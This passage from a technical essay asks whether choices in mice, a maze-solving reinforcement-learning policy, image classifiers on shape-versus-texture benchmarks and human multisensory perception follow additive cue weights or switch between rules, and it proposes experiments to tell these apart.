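Ashwood and colleagues compared the models on trials not used for fitting. For this mouse, the three-state model gained 0.09 bits per trial over the lapse model. Over 900 trials, that makes the mouse's choices 2^81, or about 2 × 10^24, times more probable under the three-state model. The three-state model predicted choices better than the lapse model for all 37 mice, though its accuracy was only modestly higher, by 2.8 percent on average. The median mouse stayed in the engaged state for 24 trials at a time and in the biased states for 13 and 12. If lapses occurred at random on 20 percent of trials, a run of lapses would last 1.25 trials on average.

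A mouse whose attention drifted gradually might also appear to have separate states if the model cut a continuous change into pieces. Ashwood and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which the cue weights drift a little on every trial. It did worse than the three-state model for all 37 mice. The two models did about equally well on simulated choices from a drifting mouse, so the three-state model doesn't automatically do better. The number of states is less certain. Four or five states predicted slightly better than three, but the researchers kept three because they were easier to interpret.

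The same method favored two or three states in 24 of 27 people who judged moving dots, but by a much smaller margin, 0.013 bits per trial for two states. The two states differed mainly in which answer people leaned toward.

Later experiments linked the states to measurements that the models had not used. Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, trained 13 mice to classify sounds or patterns and found three to five states per mouse. Their models predicted 75.7 percent of choices, 10.8 percent better than a model with one fixed strategy. They could tell a mouse's best state from a disengaged one with 88 percent accuracy, using pupil size and movement just before each trial and the recent variability of both. This link would be unlikely if the states were only a convenient way to fit choices.

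*Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow, 2025) used a four-state model of 37 mice in which recent events could influence the switches between states. A mouse that had recently earned a lot of water was more likely to become disengaged, perhaps because it was no longer thirsty. The paper also shows that one mouse's smooth overall curve is a weighted average of four quite different curves, one for each state. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* found similar states in rats with another kind of model, in which evidence builds up over time until it triggers a choice.

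This kind of switching concerns how an animal chooses, and its goal may stay the same. *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* (2025) fitted a two-state model to worms crawling toward a smell, and the model described their movements better than the alternatives. Reinforcement learning, constrained only by the general statistics of the worms' movements, also produced a two-state strategy. The simulated worm's only goal was to move up the odor gradient, and switching was the best way to do it. A maze policy that switched between rules could likewise have a single goal.

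Fanny Cazettes and colleagues in Lisbon found that the brain can compute several strategies at the same time, according to Neuroscience News' *One Brain, Multiple and Simultaneous Alternative Decision Strategies*, so it doesn't necessarily drop the ones it isn't using. The maze network may be similar, since it marks the cheese even in mazes where the mouse ignores it.

The method for mice would have to be changed for the maze policy because it depends on states that persist from trial to trial. The policy has no memory, so any "state" has to be a function of the current picture. A comparable analysis would fit two rules and a gate that depends on the distances in the maze, then compare that model with a single additive rule on mazes not used for fitting.

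### The maze regression as an additive rule

The maze regression is already a single additive rule, since each of its three distances adds its own term to the log-odds regardless of the others. A weighted mixture would take the same form, though Mini and colleagues offered the fit as evidence of context-dependent goals. Neither they nor Turner and Grietzer report a regression that multiplies one distance by another.

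The fit doesn't count against gating, because an additive equation can imitate a gate closely. If a policy switches from cheese to corner once some weighted total of the distances passes a cutoff, a logistic regression on those distances will fit the cutoff and predict the correct side. The researchers judged their regressions by accuracy, which depends only on which outcome is predicted, not on the probability assigned to it. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese in 75 of 100 runs of a maze. A rule that assigns the cheese a probability of 0.75 and one that assigns it 0.99 will both predict "cheese" every time and be right 75 times. Yet the 100 outcomes are about 10^26 times more probable under the first rule. The mouse studies compared models by the probability each gave to the observed outcomes, and the maze data would support the same comparison if they included several runs per maze.

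In Mini and colleagues' first regression, the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. They had expected the opposite, since a mouse far from the corner is in a situation less like its training, and they suspected that the regression needed a more sophisticated structure. It may, but a simple additive rule also predicts this relationship if a distant corner is a weaker cue.

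### Experiments that could separate the rules

An obvious first experiment is to keep one maze, vary one distance and measure the log-odds at the decision square. The experimenter has to vary the distance by moving walls to reroute the path, because moving the cheese changes several distances at once and may even change where the decision square is.

The maze generator limits how finely a sweep can vary path length. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* notes that every square with two even coordinates is open, every square with two odd coordinates is a wall, and the mazes have no loops. Paths can therefore branch only at squares with two even coordinates. If the cheese is also on such a square, rerouting the path changes its length by a multiple of 4 steps. A sweep might cover 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 steps. Under an additive rule whose evidence falls steadily, the log-odds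 might be 1.6, 0.8, 0, −0.8 and −1.6. Under a strict gate with a cutoff at 10 steps, they might be 1.6, 1.6, −1.6, −1.6 and −1.6.

A sharp drop would still not prove gating. An additive rule requires only that each cue adds its own term, and the cheese's term could itself fall off sharply with distance. To show a gate, the experimenter has to vary the corner as well and see whether its effect depends on the cheese. These invented log-odds show the difference:

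| Rule and cheese position | Long walk to the corner | Short walk to the corner | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, cheese near | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Additive, cheese far | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gate, cheese near | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Gate, cheese far | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |

Under the additive rule, bringing the corner closer lowers the log-odds of the cheese path by the same amount in both rows. Under the gate, the corner has no effect while the cheese rule is in control. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one distance depends on the other, and in a regression it appears as a coefficient on the product of the two distances. The discounting policy described earlier would also show no interaction, since its log-odds are a cheese term minus a corner term. The test can therefore provide evidence for or against gating, but it can't distinguish one goal from a weighted mixture.

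Measuring the drops in probability instead of log-odds can make an interaction appear where none exists. The additive rule's drops are 15 percentage points with the cheese near and 24 with the cheese far, although both are 1.0 in log-odds. Averaging over mazes before converting to log-odds can also create a false interaction. Suppose the additive rule holds in two mazes, with all the log-odds 3 higher than in the table in one maze and 3 lower in the other. Every drop is still 1.0, but averaging the two mazes' probabilities and then taking log-odds gives a drop of 0.33 with the cheese near and 0.19 with the cheese far. Converting each maze's probabilities to log-odds before averaging avoids this error.

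A stricter test is to predict a combination left out of the fitting. From the first three additive values in the table, the additive rule gives 0.5 + 1.0 − 2.0 = −0.5 for far cheese and a near corner, a probability of 0.38. The same calculation with the gated policy's values also gives −0.5, but that policy's true value is −1.5, a probability of 0.18. Turner and Grietzer tested their regressions on randomly held-out mazes, but those mazes resembled the ones used for fitting, so a wrong rule could still do well.

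Apparently nobody has published any of these tests on the maze policy in full. Hand-edited mazes come closest to a sweep, but the published comparison shows only a short and a long path, which isn't enough to show the shape of the curve between them. Mini and colleagues also placed cheese on each open square of a maze in turn and reported path probabilities from the mouse's starting position, but moving the cheese changes several distances together. Another of their plots shows that success in steering the mouse declines with distance from the route to the corner. The plot averages over 100 mazes of different sizes, and the small mazes contribute only short distances, so maze size may account for some of the decline.

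Adding a product term to the existing regression would take little effort, since the researchers released their data and code. The full experiment needs new mazes but little computing. Pairing five walking distances to the cheese with five to the corner, with 100 mazes for each combination, gives 2,500 pictures, and the network processes each one once. The 10,000 runs behind the regression took far more computing, because the network processes a new picture for every move.

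## Does an intermediate shape fraction measure a cue's weight?

The shape fraction is how often an image classifier gives the shape answer. It depends not only on the weight of shape in the network's decisions but also on how strong each cue is in the test images and which labels the network may choose. A shape fraction of 43 percent therefore does not show that shape has a weight of 0.43.

### The benchmark and its scores

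Geirhos and colleagues made the standard test from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. Both sets cover 16 categories evenly, including bear, bottle, clock and truck. The animal textures typically show skin or fur, while many of the textures for manufactured objects show copies of the object side by side, such as many bottles for "bottle". The researchers made 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations of object and texture, so each texture photograph appears in about 27 images on average.

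Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks chose from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which the researchers grouped into the same 16 categories. The shape fraction is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue.

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues published new scores on the same images. They calculated the shape fraction once with a restricted set of labels and once with all of ImageNet's labels.

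| Observer | 2018 score | 2026, restricted labels | 2026, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.96 | – | – |
| AlexNet | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.31 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| VGG-16 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-152 | – | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| InceptionV3 | – | 0.50 | 0.56 |

ResNet-50's restricted score matches the original, but AlexNet's is much lower, perhaps because the two groups used different trained copies of AlexNet. InceptionV3 is the most evenly split network in the table.

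Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, put the typical score for networks at 0.2 to 0.4, but training can raise it much higher. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that began blurred, faint and nearly gray and became clearer on a schedule modeled on human eyesight from birth to age 25. On 1.5 million images, the version with the strongest early restrictions scored 0.90, compared with 0.34 for ordinary training. On a smaller set, it scored 0.94.

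### Equal weights, different fractions

Suppose a network follows the additive rule and gives shape and texture the same weight. It names the shape whenever the log-odds of shape against texture are above zero. Texture provides slightly more evidence in these images, so the log-odds average −1. If they follow a bell curve, the shape fraction depends on how much the images differ:

| Standard deviation of the log-odds across images | Shape fraction |
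|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 5 | 42% |

The cue weights are equal in every row. More varied images move the fraction toward one half, since more of them have a strong shape or a weak texture. A network with unequal weights could produce the same three fractions on other images, because a conflict test measures only the product of weight and evidence strength.

### Answers that match neither cue

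The fraction leaves out the many answers that match neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize. When Kim and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained convolutional networks with all labels available, the networks on average named the shape in 4 percent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 percent. The fraction therefore left out about three quarters of their answers.

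Because the score is a ratio, it also doesn't show how often a network recognizes anything. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that names the shape in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent. It scores 0.8, the same as a network that names them in 80 and 20 percent. The first network names neither in nine images out of ten, so its score is weak evidence of how it uses shape.

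Guessing also changes the score. A network that picks at random from 16 categories names the shape and the texture equally often, so its shape fraction is 50 percent. Suppose another network doesn't use shape at all, but recognizes the texture in 20 percent of the images and guesses on the rest. A sixteenth of those guesses, or 5 percent of all answers, will match the shape, and another 5 percent will match the texture. Its shape fraction is still 5 / (5 + 25), or 17 percent, which was VGG-16's score in 2018.

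Something similar may have happened when Kim and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored inside ResNets from 32 bits to 2. The networks became less accurate at ordinary recognition and at recognizing separate pictures of shapes and textures, but their shape fractions rose. More guessing would raise a fraction that starts near 0.2, although the loss of precision could also have damaged texture recognition more than shape recognition.

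### Cues that are hard to recognize

All four original networks recognized the source photographs, but a shape or texture may be much harder to recognize after style transfer has combined the two. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard that is no longer recognizable when covered in elephant skin.

They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. The participants got the shape right 78 percent of the time and the texture 42 percent. They also disagreed with each other more about textures than about shapes. Fleiss' kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 means that raters always agree and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would predict.

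Given these accuracies, even people with no preference for shape would probably score above one half. Suppose a person recognizes the two cues independently at those rates, picks one at random when both are recognizable, and never guesses. That person would name the shape in about 62 percent of images and the texture in about 26 percent, for a shape fraction of 0.71. The human score of 0.96 is well above that, so people probably prefer shape, but less strongly than one would infer from the score alone.

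Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise a related objection to the human experiment. The icons participants clicked on showed object outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape when they were unsure.

They also argue that, for networks, the images favor texture. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so an airplane with a clock texture has bits of clock all over the picture. Convolutional networks combine information from every part of the image, and the texture is present in more parts than the shape. The transferred texture also includes colors and pieces of contour, so a network that answers "clock" may be responding to the curved edge of a dial, which is arguably a shape.

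Kim and colleagues found evidence of this mixing. They compared how well networks recognized each category in the conflict images with how well they recognized it from silhouettes and from edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but hardly with accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on these pictures, which show only shape.

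### Restricting the labels

A network's answer can change when the experimenter removes labels. Suppose its first choice is "rabbit", its second "cat" and its third "dog". If "rabbit" isn't an option, the experimenter records "cat" and counts the network as having recognized a cat.

Kim and colleagues report that restricting the labels raised the convolutional networks' average accuracy on the conflict images from 4 to 20 percent for shape and from 21 to 30 percent for texture. These averages imply that the shape fraction rose from 16 percent (4 / 25) to 40 percent (20 / 50), so the choice of labels would greatly affect it.

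Their scores for individual networks don't support such a large effect. The average shape fraction of the 14 convolutional networks they list is 17 percent with all labels and 19 percent with restricted labels. The first figure is close to the 16 percent from the accuracies, but the second is far below 40 percent.

Averaging the networks differently can't explain the gap. Only InceptionV3 scores above 0.30 with restricted labels. Even if it matched one of the two cues on every image, the 14 networks' combined fraction couldn't exceed about 32 percent if half their answers match a cue. So the restricted accuracies and the restricted fractions apparently come from different calculations. The individual scores suggest that restricting the labels greatly increases the number of answers that count but usually changes the fraction by only a few points.

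### Testing each cue on its own pictures

Kim and colleagues' replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, uses separate pictures for shape and texture. Its 6,000 images cover 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as the strawberry. The shape pictures are white contours on black. The researchers made the texture pictures by cutting patches from inside an object and rearranging them.

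The benchmark gives a network one score for each cue. For each picture, the network ranks all ImageNet labels, and the picture's score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and 1/100 for hundredth. The average over the pictures is the network's sensitivity to that cue.

People recognized these cues much better than those in the conflict images. They named 99 percent of the shapes and 87 percent of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. The convolutional networks' first choice was right for 46 percent of the shapes and 63 percent of the textures, so the two cues were still not equally easy for the networks.

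The sensitivities of some networks look quite different from their shape fractions on the original benchmark:

| Network | Shape fraction (restricted labels) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9, limited to tiny patches | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

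BagNet-9 and VGG-16 have similar shape fractions, but BagNet-9 can barely recognize shapes, while VGG-16 recognizes them about as well as ResNet-50. A low shape fraction therefore doesn't show that a network can't recognize shapes.

A high fraction doesn't show that a network is good at recognizing shapes either. The network in the last row was trained to resist small image changes designed to fool it. Its shape fraction is more than three times that of the ordinary ResNet-50, yet it is worse at recognizing shapes on their own. Lu and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in a ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images. Such networks have some of the highest shape fractions, but this one named only 14 percent of the abstract shapes hidden in pictures of scenes, compared with 9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36 percent for Lu and colleagues' own network.

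Kim and colleagues attribute the high shape fraction after adversarial training to a flaw in the old benchmark, because they expected such training to favor neither cue. But the high fraction could also reflect a change in cue weights. The network's ability to recognize each cue alone fell only moderately, while its ratio of shape to texture answers on conflict images rose from about 0.3 to 2.8. If the training reduced the weight of texture when both cues are present, REFINED-BIAS wouldn't detect it, because none of its pictures contains a conflict. The training might equally have made the network ignore the fine patterns that style transfer adds. Telling these explanations apart would require both single-cue and conflict versions of the same pictures.

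The researchers also checked whether their benchmark gave the results they expected. Using 32 versions of ResNet-50, they tested whether four training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised the preference for shape. All four did so significantly on REFINED-BIAS, but only one did on the old benchmark. Another method, which mixes training images or masks parts of them, significantly lowered the preference on the old benchmark. With restricted labels, all eight networks trained this way had slightly lower shape fractions than the ordinary ResNet-50. The remaining two methods made no significant difference on the old benchmark, but one of these results rests on just three networks, trained on images with altered textures or conflicting cues. Their shape fractions were 0.23, 0.31 and 0.37, all above the ordinary network's 0.22, so the old benchmark may have picked up a real effect,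 but with too few networks for it to be statistically significant.

The choice of categories also affects results on the new benchmark. When Kim and colleagues used categories without such distinctive shapes or textures, none of the four methods produced a significant preference for shape.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, 50 in each of 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A three-by-three grid mainly breaks up the object's overall outline, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up its parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed color by converting the pictures to gray.

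Twenty people classified the pictures by clicking on category names instead of icons, and could answer "not clear". Each person saw only one version of each picture. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that people and networks kept:

| Observer | Outline disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
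| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the pieces were shuffled. Each piece keeps its texture, so shuffling should have hardly affected a network that recognized objects mainly by texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, and have no inherent bias toward texture. They also found that the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy with modern training, so the dependence on local shape isn't fixed by the architecture.

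The comparison between shape and texture is less even than it looks in the table. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left only about 18 percent of the shape. Removing more texture might have lowered the network's accuracy further. Shuffling also adds artificial lines between the pieces. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the lines from an eight-by-eight shuffle over intact pictures. The basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on these and 0.07 on pictures with shuffled pieces, so the lines lower the score considerably, but much less than the shuffling does.

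Suppression shows how much a network depends on a cue when the other cues are still present, but not which cue it follows when they conflict. Suppose that, in a choice between two labels, shape adds 3 to the log-odds of the right answer and texture adds 6. Without texture, the log-odds are 3 and the network is still right 95 percent of the time. If the texture supports the other label, the log-odds of the shape answer are 3 − 6 = −3, and the network follows texture 95 percent of the time.

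A switching network could also pass the suppression test by following texture when the texture is clear and falling back on shape when it isn't. Smoothing the surface would then change which cue the network uses, so its accuracy on smoothed pictures would be no evidence of how it chooses between two clear cues.

This argument explains how a network can strongly prefer texture and still do well on smoothed pictures, but not why the basic ResNet-50 did so badly on shuffled ones, where texture was intact. That may be partly because the two groups distinguish shape from texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they accept a crowd of bottles as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of a bottle's neck as local shape. A network that relies on bottle necks would therefore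 count as texture-biased in the first experiment and as dependent on local shape in the second.

### Close calls or firm decisions?

The published scores cover the whole test or a single category, so they don't show whether a fraction near one half comes from near-ties between the cues or from firm decisions for one cue on some items and the other cue on others.

The example of the cat in elephant skin shows that at least one decision was firm. ResNet-50 gave 63.9 percent to "Indian elephant", 26.4 percent to "indri" (a kind of lemur) and 9.6 percent to "black swan". Allowing for rounding, that leaves at most about 0.3 percent for all other labels, including every kind of cat, so the odds of elephant against cat were more than 200 to 1. But Geirhos and colleagues chose this image to illustrate texture bias, so it may not be typical.

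Other results also show that shape preference varies between categories. After training on pictures repainted in random styles, ResNet-50 had an overall shape fraction of 0.81, but in many categories it preferred shape almost as strongly as humans do, so its shape fraction must have been well below 0.81 in some of the others. Burgert and colleagues found differences between categories in ordinary ImageNet photographs too. The network depended more on local shape than on texture in 88 percent of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but it depended unusually little on local shape for zebras, spider's webs and guacamole.

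Lu and colleagues plot the spread of shape fractions over the 16 categories and use the median as a network's overall score. They find that the preference for shape was most consistent across categories when training imitated the development of sharpness, contrast and color vision together. A median can differ greatly from a fraction calculated over all images. Suppose a network scores 0.2 in nine categories and 0.9 in the other seven, with equal numbers of matching answers in each. The fraction over all images is 0.51 and the median is 0.2, but neither shows that the network nearly always follows shape in seven categories.

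Even a category score of one half could come from firm decisions in both directions. Recording the log-odds of the shape label against the texture label for each of the 1,280 images would show whether it does for a given network, and would take only one pass through the test. This would help predict what happens when the cues change slightly. Suppose one network's log-odds all lie between −0.2 and 0.2, evenly divided around zero, while another's are +5 on half the images and −5 on the rest. Both have a shape fraction of 0.5. If sharper contours add 0.5 to the log-odds on every image, the first network's shape fraction rises to 1, and the second's stays at 0.5.

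However, firm decisions wouldn't be evidence of gating, because an additive network would produce the same pattern if half the images had a very clear shape and a faint texture, and the other half had the reverse.

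## Does weighting break down when the cues disagree strongly?

A voice that comes from slightly to the left of a moving mouth seems to come from the mouth. If the voice comes from the other side of the room, the mouth has little effect on where people hear it. An average with fixed weights can't describe both cases, because it would always shift the voice toward the mouth by the same fraction of the distance between them. People may switch to a different rule when cues conflict strongly, or they may follow a single rule that takes into account whether the two cues belong together.

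### The causal inference model

In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) worked out the second explanation for an observer who sees a flash and hears a sound at the same moment. In their model, a single source produces both with probability p_common. Otherwise there are two sources with unrelated positions. Source positions follow a bell curve centered straight ahead, with standard deviation σ_P. The observer receives only noisy measurements of the flash's position (x_V) and the sound's position (x_A), with errors of standard deviation σ_V and σ_A.

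The observer first uses Bayes' rule to judge how likely it is that there is one source:

P(one source) = p_common × L₁ / [p_common × L₁ + (1 − p_common) × L₂]

L₁ is the probability density of the two measurements if they have one source, and L₂ is the density if they have two. When the measurements are far apart, L₁ is very small, because one source could have produced them only through a large error.

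The observer then makes two estimates of the sound's position, measured in degrees from straight ahead:

one source: ŝ₁ = (x_V/σ_V² + x_A/σ_A²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_A² + 1/σ_P²)

two sources: ŝ₂ = (x_A/σ_A²) / (1/σ_A² + 1/σ_P²)

The one-source estimate weights sight and hearing by their reliability, and the two-source estimate does not use the flash. Both are somewhat closer to straight ahead than the measurements are.

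The model still needs a rule for turning the two estimates into an answer. With averaging, the observer reports P(one source) × ŝ₁ + P(two sources) × ŝ₂, which minimizes the mean squared error. With selection, the observer reports only the estimate for the more likely case. With probability matching, the observer picks a case at random in proportion to its probability, so when the probability of one source is 70 percent, the observer reports the one-source estimate in 70 percent of such trials.

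Selection is a strict gate that depends on how well the cues agree. Probability matching has the same form as the gating formula introduced at the start, with P(one source) as the gate. Averaging instead uses P(one source) to blend the estimates.

### A small and a large conflict

Suppose, for simplicity, that the observer sees the flash's position exactly and that hearing has a standard deviation of 8 degrees. One source and two sources are equally likely beforehand, and a separate sound is equally likely to come from anywhere in an 80-degree range. The one-source estimate is then the flash's position, and the two-source estimate is where the observer heard the sound.

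If the observer hears the sound d degrees from the flash, the odds that the flash and sound share one source are about 4 × e^(−d²/128). The 4 is the peak of the bell curve for hearing, about 0.05 per degree, divided by the flat density for a separate sound, 1/80 per degree. The table gives the reported position of the sound, in degrees from the flash.

| Sound heard at | P(one source) | Averaging | Selection | Probability matching |
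|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 0.71 | 2.3° | 0° | 0° in 71% of trials, 8° in 29% |
| 16° | 0.35 | 10.4° | 16° | 0° in 35% of trials, 16° in 65% |
| 24° | 0.04 | 23.0° | 24° | 0° in 4% of trials, 24° in 96% |

Under averaging, the flash shifts the reported location of the sound by 5.7 degrees in the first row, 5.6 in the second and 1.0 in the third. A fixed weight of 0.71 would shift it by 17 degrees in the third row.

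An experimenter controls where the sound is but not where the observer hears it, which varies from trial to trial. Over many trials, the reports would be distributed like this, with positions measured from the flash toward the sound:

| True position of the sound | Strategy | Reports below 4° | 4° to 13° | Above 13° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | Averaging | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| 8° | Selection | 75% | 0% | 25% |
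| 8° | Probability matching | 67% | 14% | 19% |
| 24° | Averaging | 5% | 16% | 79% |
| 24° | Selection | 9% | 0% | 91% |
| 24° | Probability matching | 14% | 3% | 83% |

With the small conflict, most reports are near the flash under every strategy, and with the large conflict most are far from it. An experimenter who tested only the large conflict might conclude that the observer had switched to relying on hearing, even if the observer averaged on every trial. The shape of the distribution distinguishes the strategies more clearly. Averaging produces a single hump. Selection produces two clusters with a gap between them, because the observer jumps from one estimate to the other when the sound seems about 13 degrees away. Probability matching also produces two clusters, but some reports fall between them.

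### Which strategy people use

Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 students. On each trial, a flash and a burst of noise each came from one of five positions spaced 5 degrees apart, sometimes the same one, and the students pressed buttons to report where each came from. With four fitted parameters, the averaging version explained 97 percent of the variation in 250 response frequencies. Its log-likelihood per student was on average 25 higher than that of a model that never combines the cues, and 311 higher than that of a model that always does. The model that always combines them fits so badly because it predicts that people hear the sound almost exactly where they see the flash, however far apart the two are.

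The fitted errors were about 2 degrees for sight and 9 degrees for hearing, and the prior probability of a common source was 0.28. With the average fitted values, an observer who measured both the flash and the sound straight ahead would assign a probability of just 0.39 to a common source. This helps explain why the flash shifted the reported location of the sound much less than reliability weighting alone would predict.

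The students' responses generally had a single peak, which shifted toward the other cue, as averaging predicts. However, Körding and colleagues didn't test selection or probability matching. Their plots also average responses across students on a five-button scale, which could blur two peaks into one.

Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, compared the three strategies person by person. They had 146 people point to flashes and sounds with a cursor, which gave much finer responses than buttons. The five positions were 6.5 degrees apart, so the largest conflict was 26 degrees. For 110 people, one strategy fitted clearly better than the other two:

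| Best-fitting strategy | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probability matching | 82 | 75% |
| Averaging | 18 | 16% |
| Selection | 10 | 9% |

Probability matching remained the most common strategy when the researchers included all 146 people (64 percent), and also when they gave each selecting observer a personal threshold instead of 0.5. But probability matching is mathematically the same as selection with a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1 on every trial, so the data might come from people who try to select the more likely case but have an unstable threshold.

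This result is surprising because matching produces fewer correct guesses than always choosing the more likely option. If a light is green 70 percent of the time and blue 30 percent, always guessing green is right 70 percent of the time, while matching those proportions is right 58 percent of the time. Wozny and colleagues suggest that people match because they are looking for patterns, which would improve their guesses if the environment had any.

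In a later experiment, reported in *The neural dynamics of hierarchical Bayesian causal inference in multisensory perception*, Rohe, Ehlis and Noppeney (2019) showed 23 people one to four flashes together with one to four beeps and asked them to report the number of flashes or beeps. Averaging fitted the group's data better than selection or probability matching. In all but one person, it also fitted better than models that always combine the cues and models that never do. Flashes and beeps influenced people's reports of each other more when their numbers differed by at most one than when they differed by two or more.

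The two studies don't contradict each other, because counting is a different task from pointing, and Wozny and colleagues expect the strategy to depend on the task and the instructions. A minority of participants in Rohe and colleagues' study could also have used probability matching without changing the group result. Studies agree more on how integration changes with the size of the conflict. Liu and colleagues describe the change in people and other primates as gradual, with partial integration at intermediate conflicts.

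Brain imaging suggests that the brain holds both fused and separate estimates. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Rohe and Noppeney, 2015) reports separate estimates of position in visual and auditory areas, a fused estimate at a later stage, and, only at the top of the hierarchy, an estimate that allows for both a shared source and separate sources.

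### A trap in sorting trials by outcome

Körding and colleagues also applied their model to an earlier experiment in which people pointed to a sound and said whether it had the same source as a flash. When people reported two sources, they pointed farther from the flash than the sound actually was.

The model reproduces this without any repulsion. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the flash is 5 degrees to the right. On some trials, errors in hearing place the sound near the flash, and the observer infers one source. The trials where the observer infers two sources are therefore mostly those where the errors placed the sound to the left. The average reported position of the sound on these two-source trials is therefore to the left of its true position.

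The same problem could arise in a conflict test of a network. If a researcher puts the inputs on which the network "followed shape" in one group and the rest in another, the groups will differ in how strong the cues happened to be, so a difference between the groups doesn't show that the network has two ways of working.

### Conflict size is not the only variable

*Multisensory Perception of Contradictory Information in an Environment of Varying Reliability* (Nikouei Mahani, Sheybani and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which a sound was always 4 degrees to the left of a cloud of dots. On half the trials, the dots were widely scattered and hard to locate. People's judgments on these trials moved toward the sound in the second half of the experiment. When the dots were compact, their judgments stayed near the dots throughout.

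Nikouei Mahani and colleagues interpret this as people noticing that the discrepancy was constant and switching from integrating the cues to selecting the more reliable one. The evidence for the shift is modest (p = 0.043, with 19 participants). But if the interpretation is right, people can treat the same 4-degree discrepancy as a small conflict on the first trial and a large one later. A network with fixed weights and no memory of earlier inputs, such as the maze policy, can't change in this way, so testing it avoids this complication.

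### People finding their way home

In the experiments on hearing, a cue that loses its influence on the average response also stops making responses more precise. Zhao and Warren (2015) found one effect without the other in a navigation study, *How You Get There From Here*. They had 18 people walk two sides of a triangle in virtual reality and then return to their starting point. The walkers could use three towers as landmarks, or path integration, the sense of direction that comes from tracking one's own movements. While the towers were out of view, the experimenters rotated them by 15 to 135 degrees around the walker's position.

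Eleven people followed the towers at every rotation up to 90 degrees. The other seven, all tested with distant towers, ignored the towers and relied on path integration. Nobody walked in a direction between the two. Yet having both cues made people more consistent, as these standard deviations for distant towers show:

| Group | Path integration alone | Towers alone | Both | Predicted by reliability weighting |
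|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the towers | 33° | 32° | 23° | 22° |
| Ignored the towers | 36° | 37° | 27° | 24° |

In the first group, the two cues were almost equally reliable on their own. Reliability weighting therefore predicts that people would walk about 23 degrees off the original direction after a 45-degree rotation, but they walked about 45 degrees off. For rotations up to 90 degrees, however, their variability stayed close to the prediction. A researcher would conclude from direction alone that people followed one cue, but from variability alone that they blended the two.

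When the towers were rotated by 115 degrees, most of the people who had been following them still did so on the first trials, but by the last five trials, seven of the eleven relied on path integration. The large conflict may have caused this switch, but experience may also have contributed. The experimenters always presented the rotations in increasing order, so people had already done 160 trials with rotated towers before they reached 115 degrees.

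Zhao and Warren argue that causal inference models do not easily explain these results, because the models predict that direction and variability will follow the same rule. They suggest that landmarks reset a person's sense of direction without changing its precision.

Kessler, Frankenstein and Rothkopf (2024), in *Human navigation strategies and their errors result from dynamic interactions*, offer an explanation in which walkers still integrate the cues optimally. Earlier models treat the walk home as a single decision, but a walker looks and corrects many times. Kessler and colleagues simulate a walker who is uncertain about position and heading. On turning around, the walker sees the towers somewhere unexpected, trusts them, concludes that the estimated heading was wrong, and sets off in a direction consistent with the towers. On the way, the towers help correct small errors in walking,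 so the endpoints vary less even though they are all in the wrong place.

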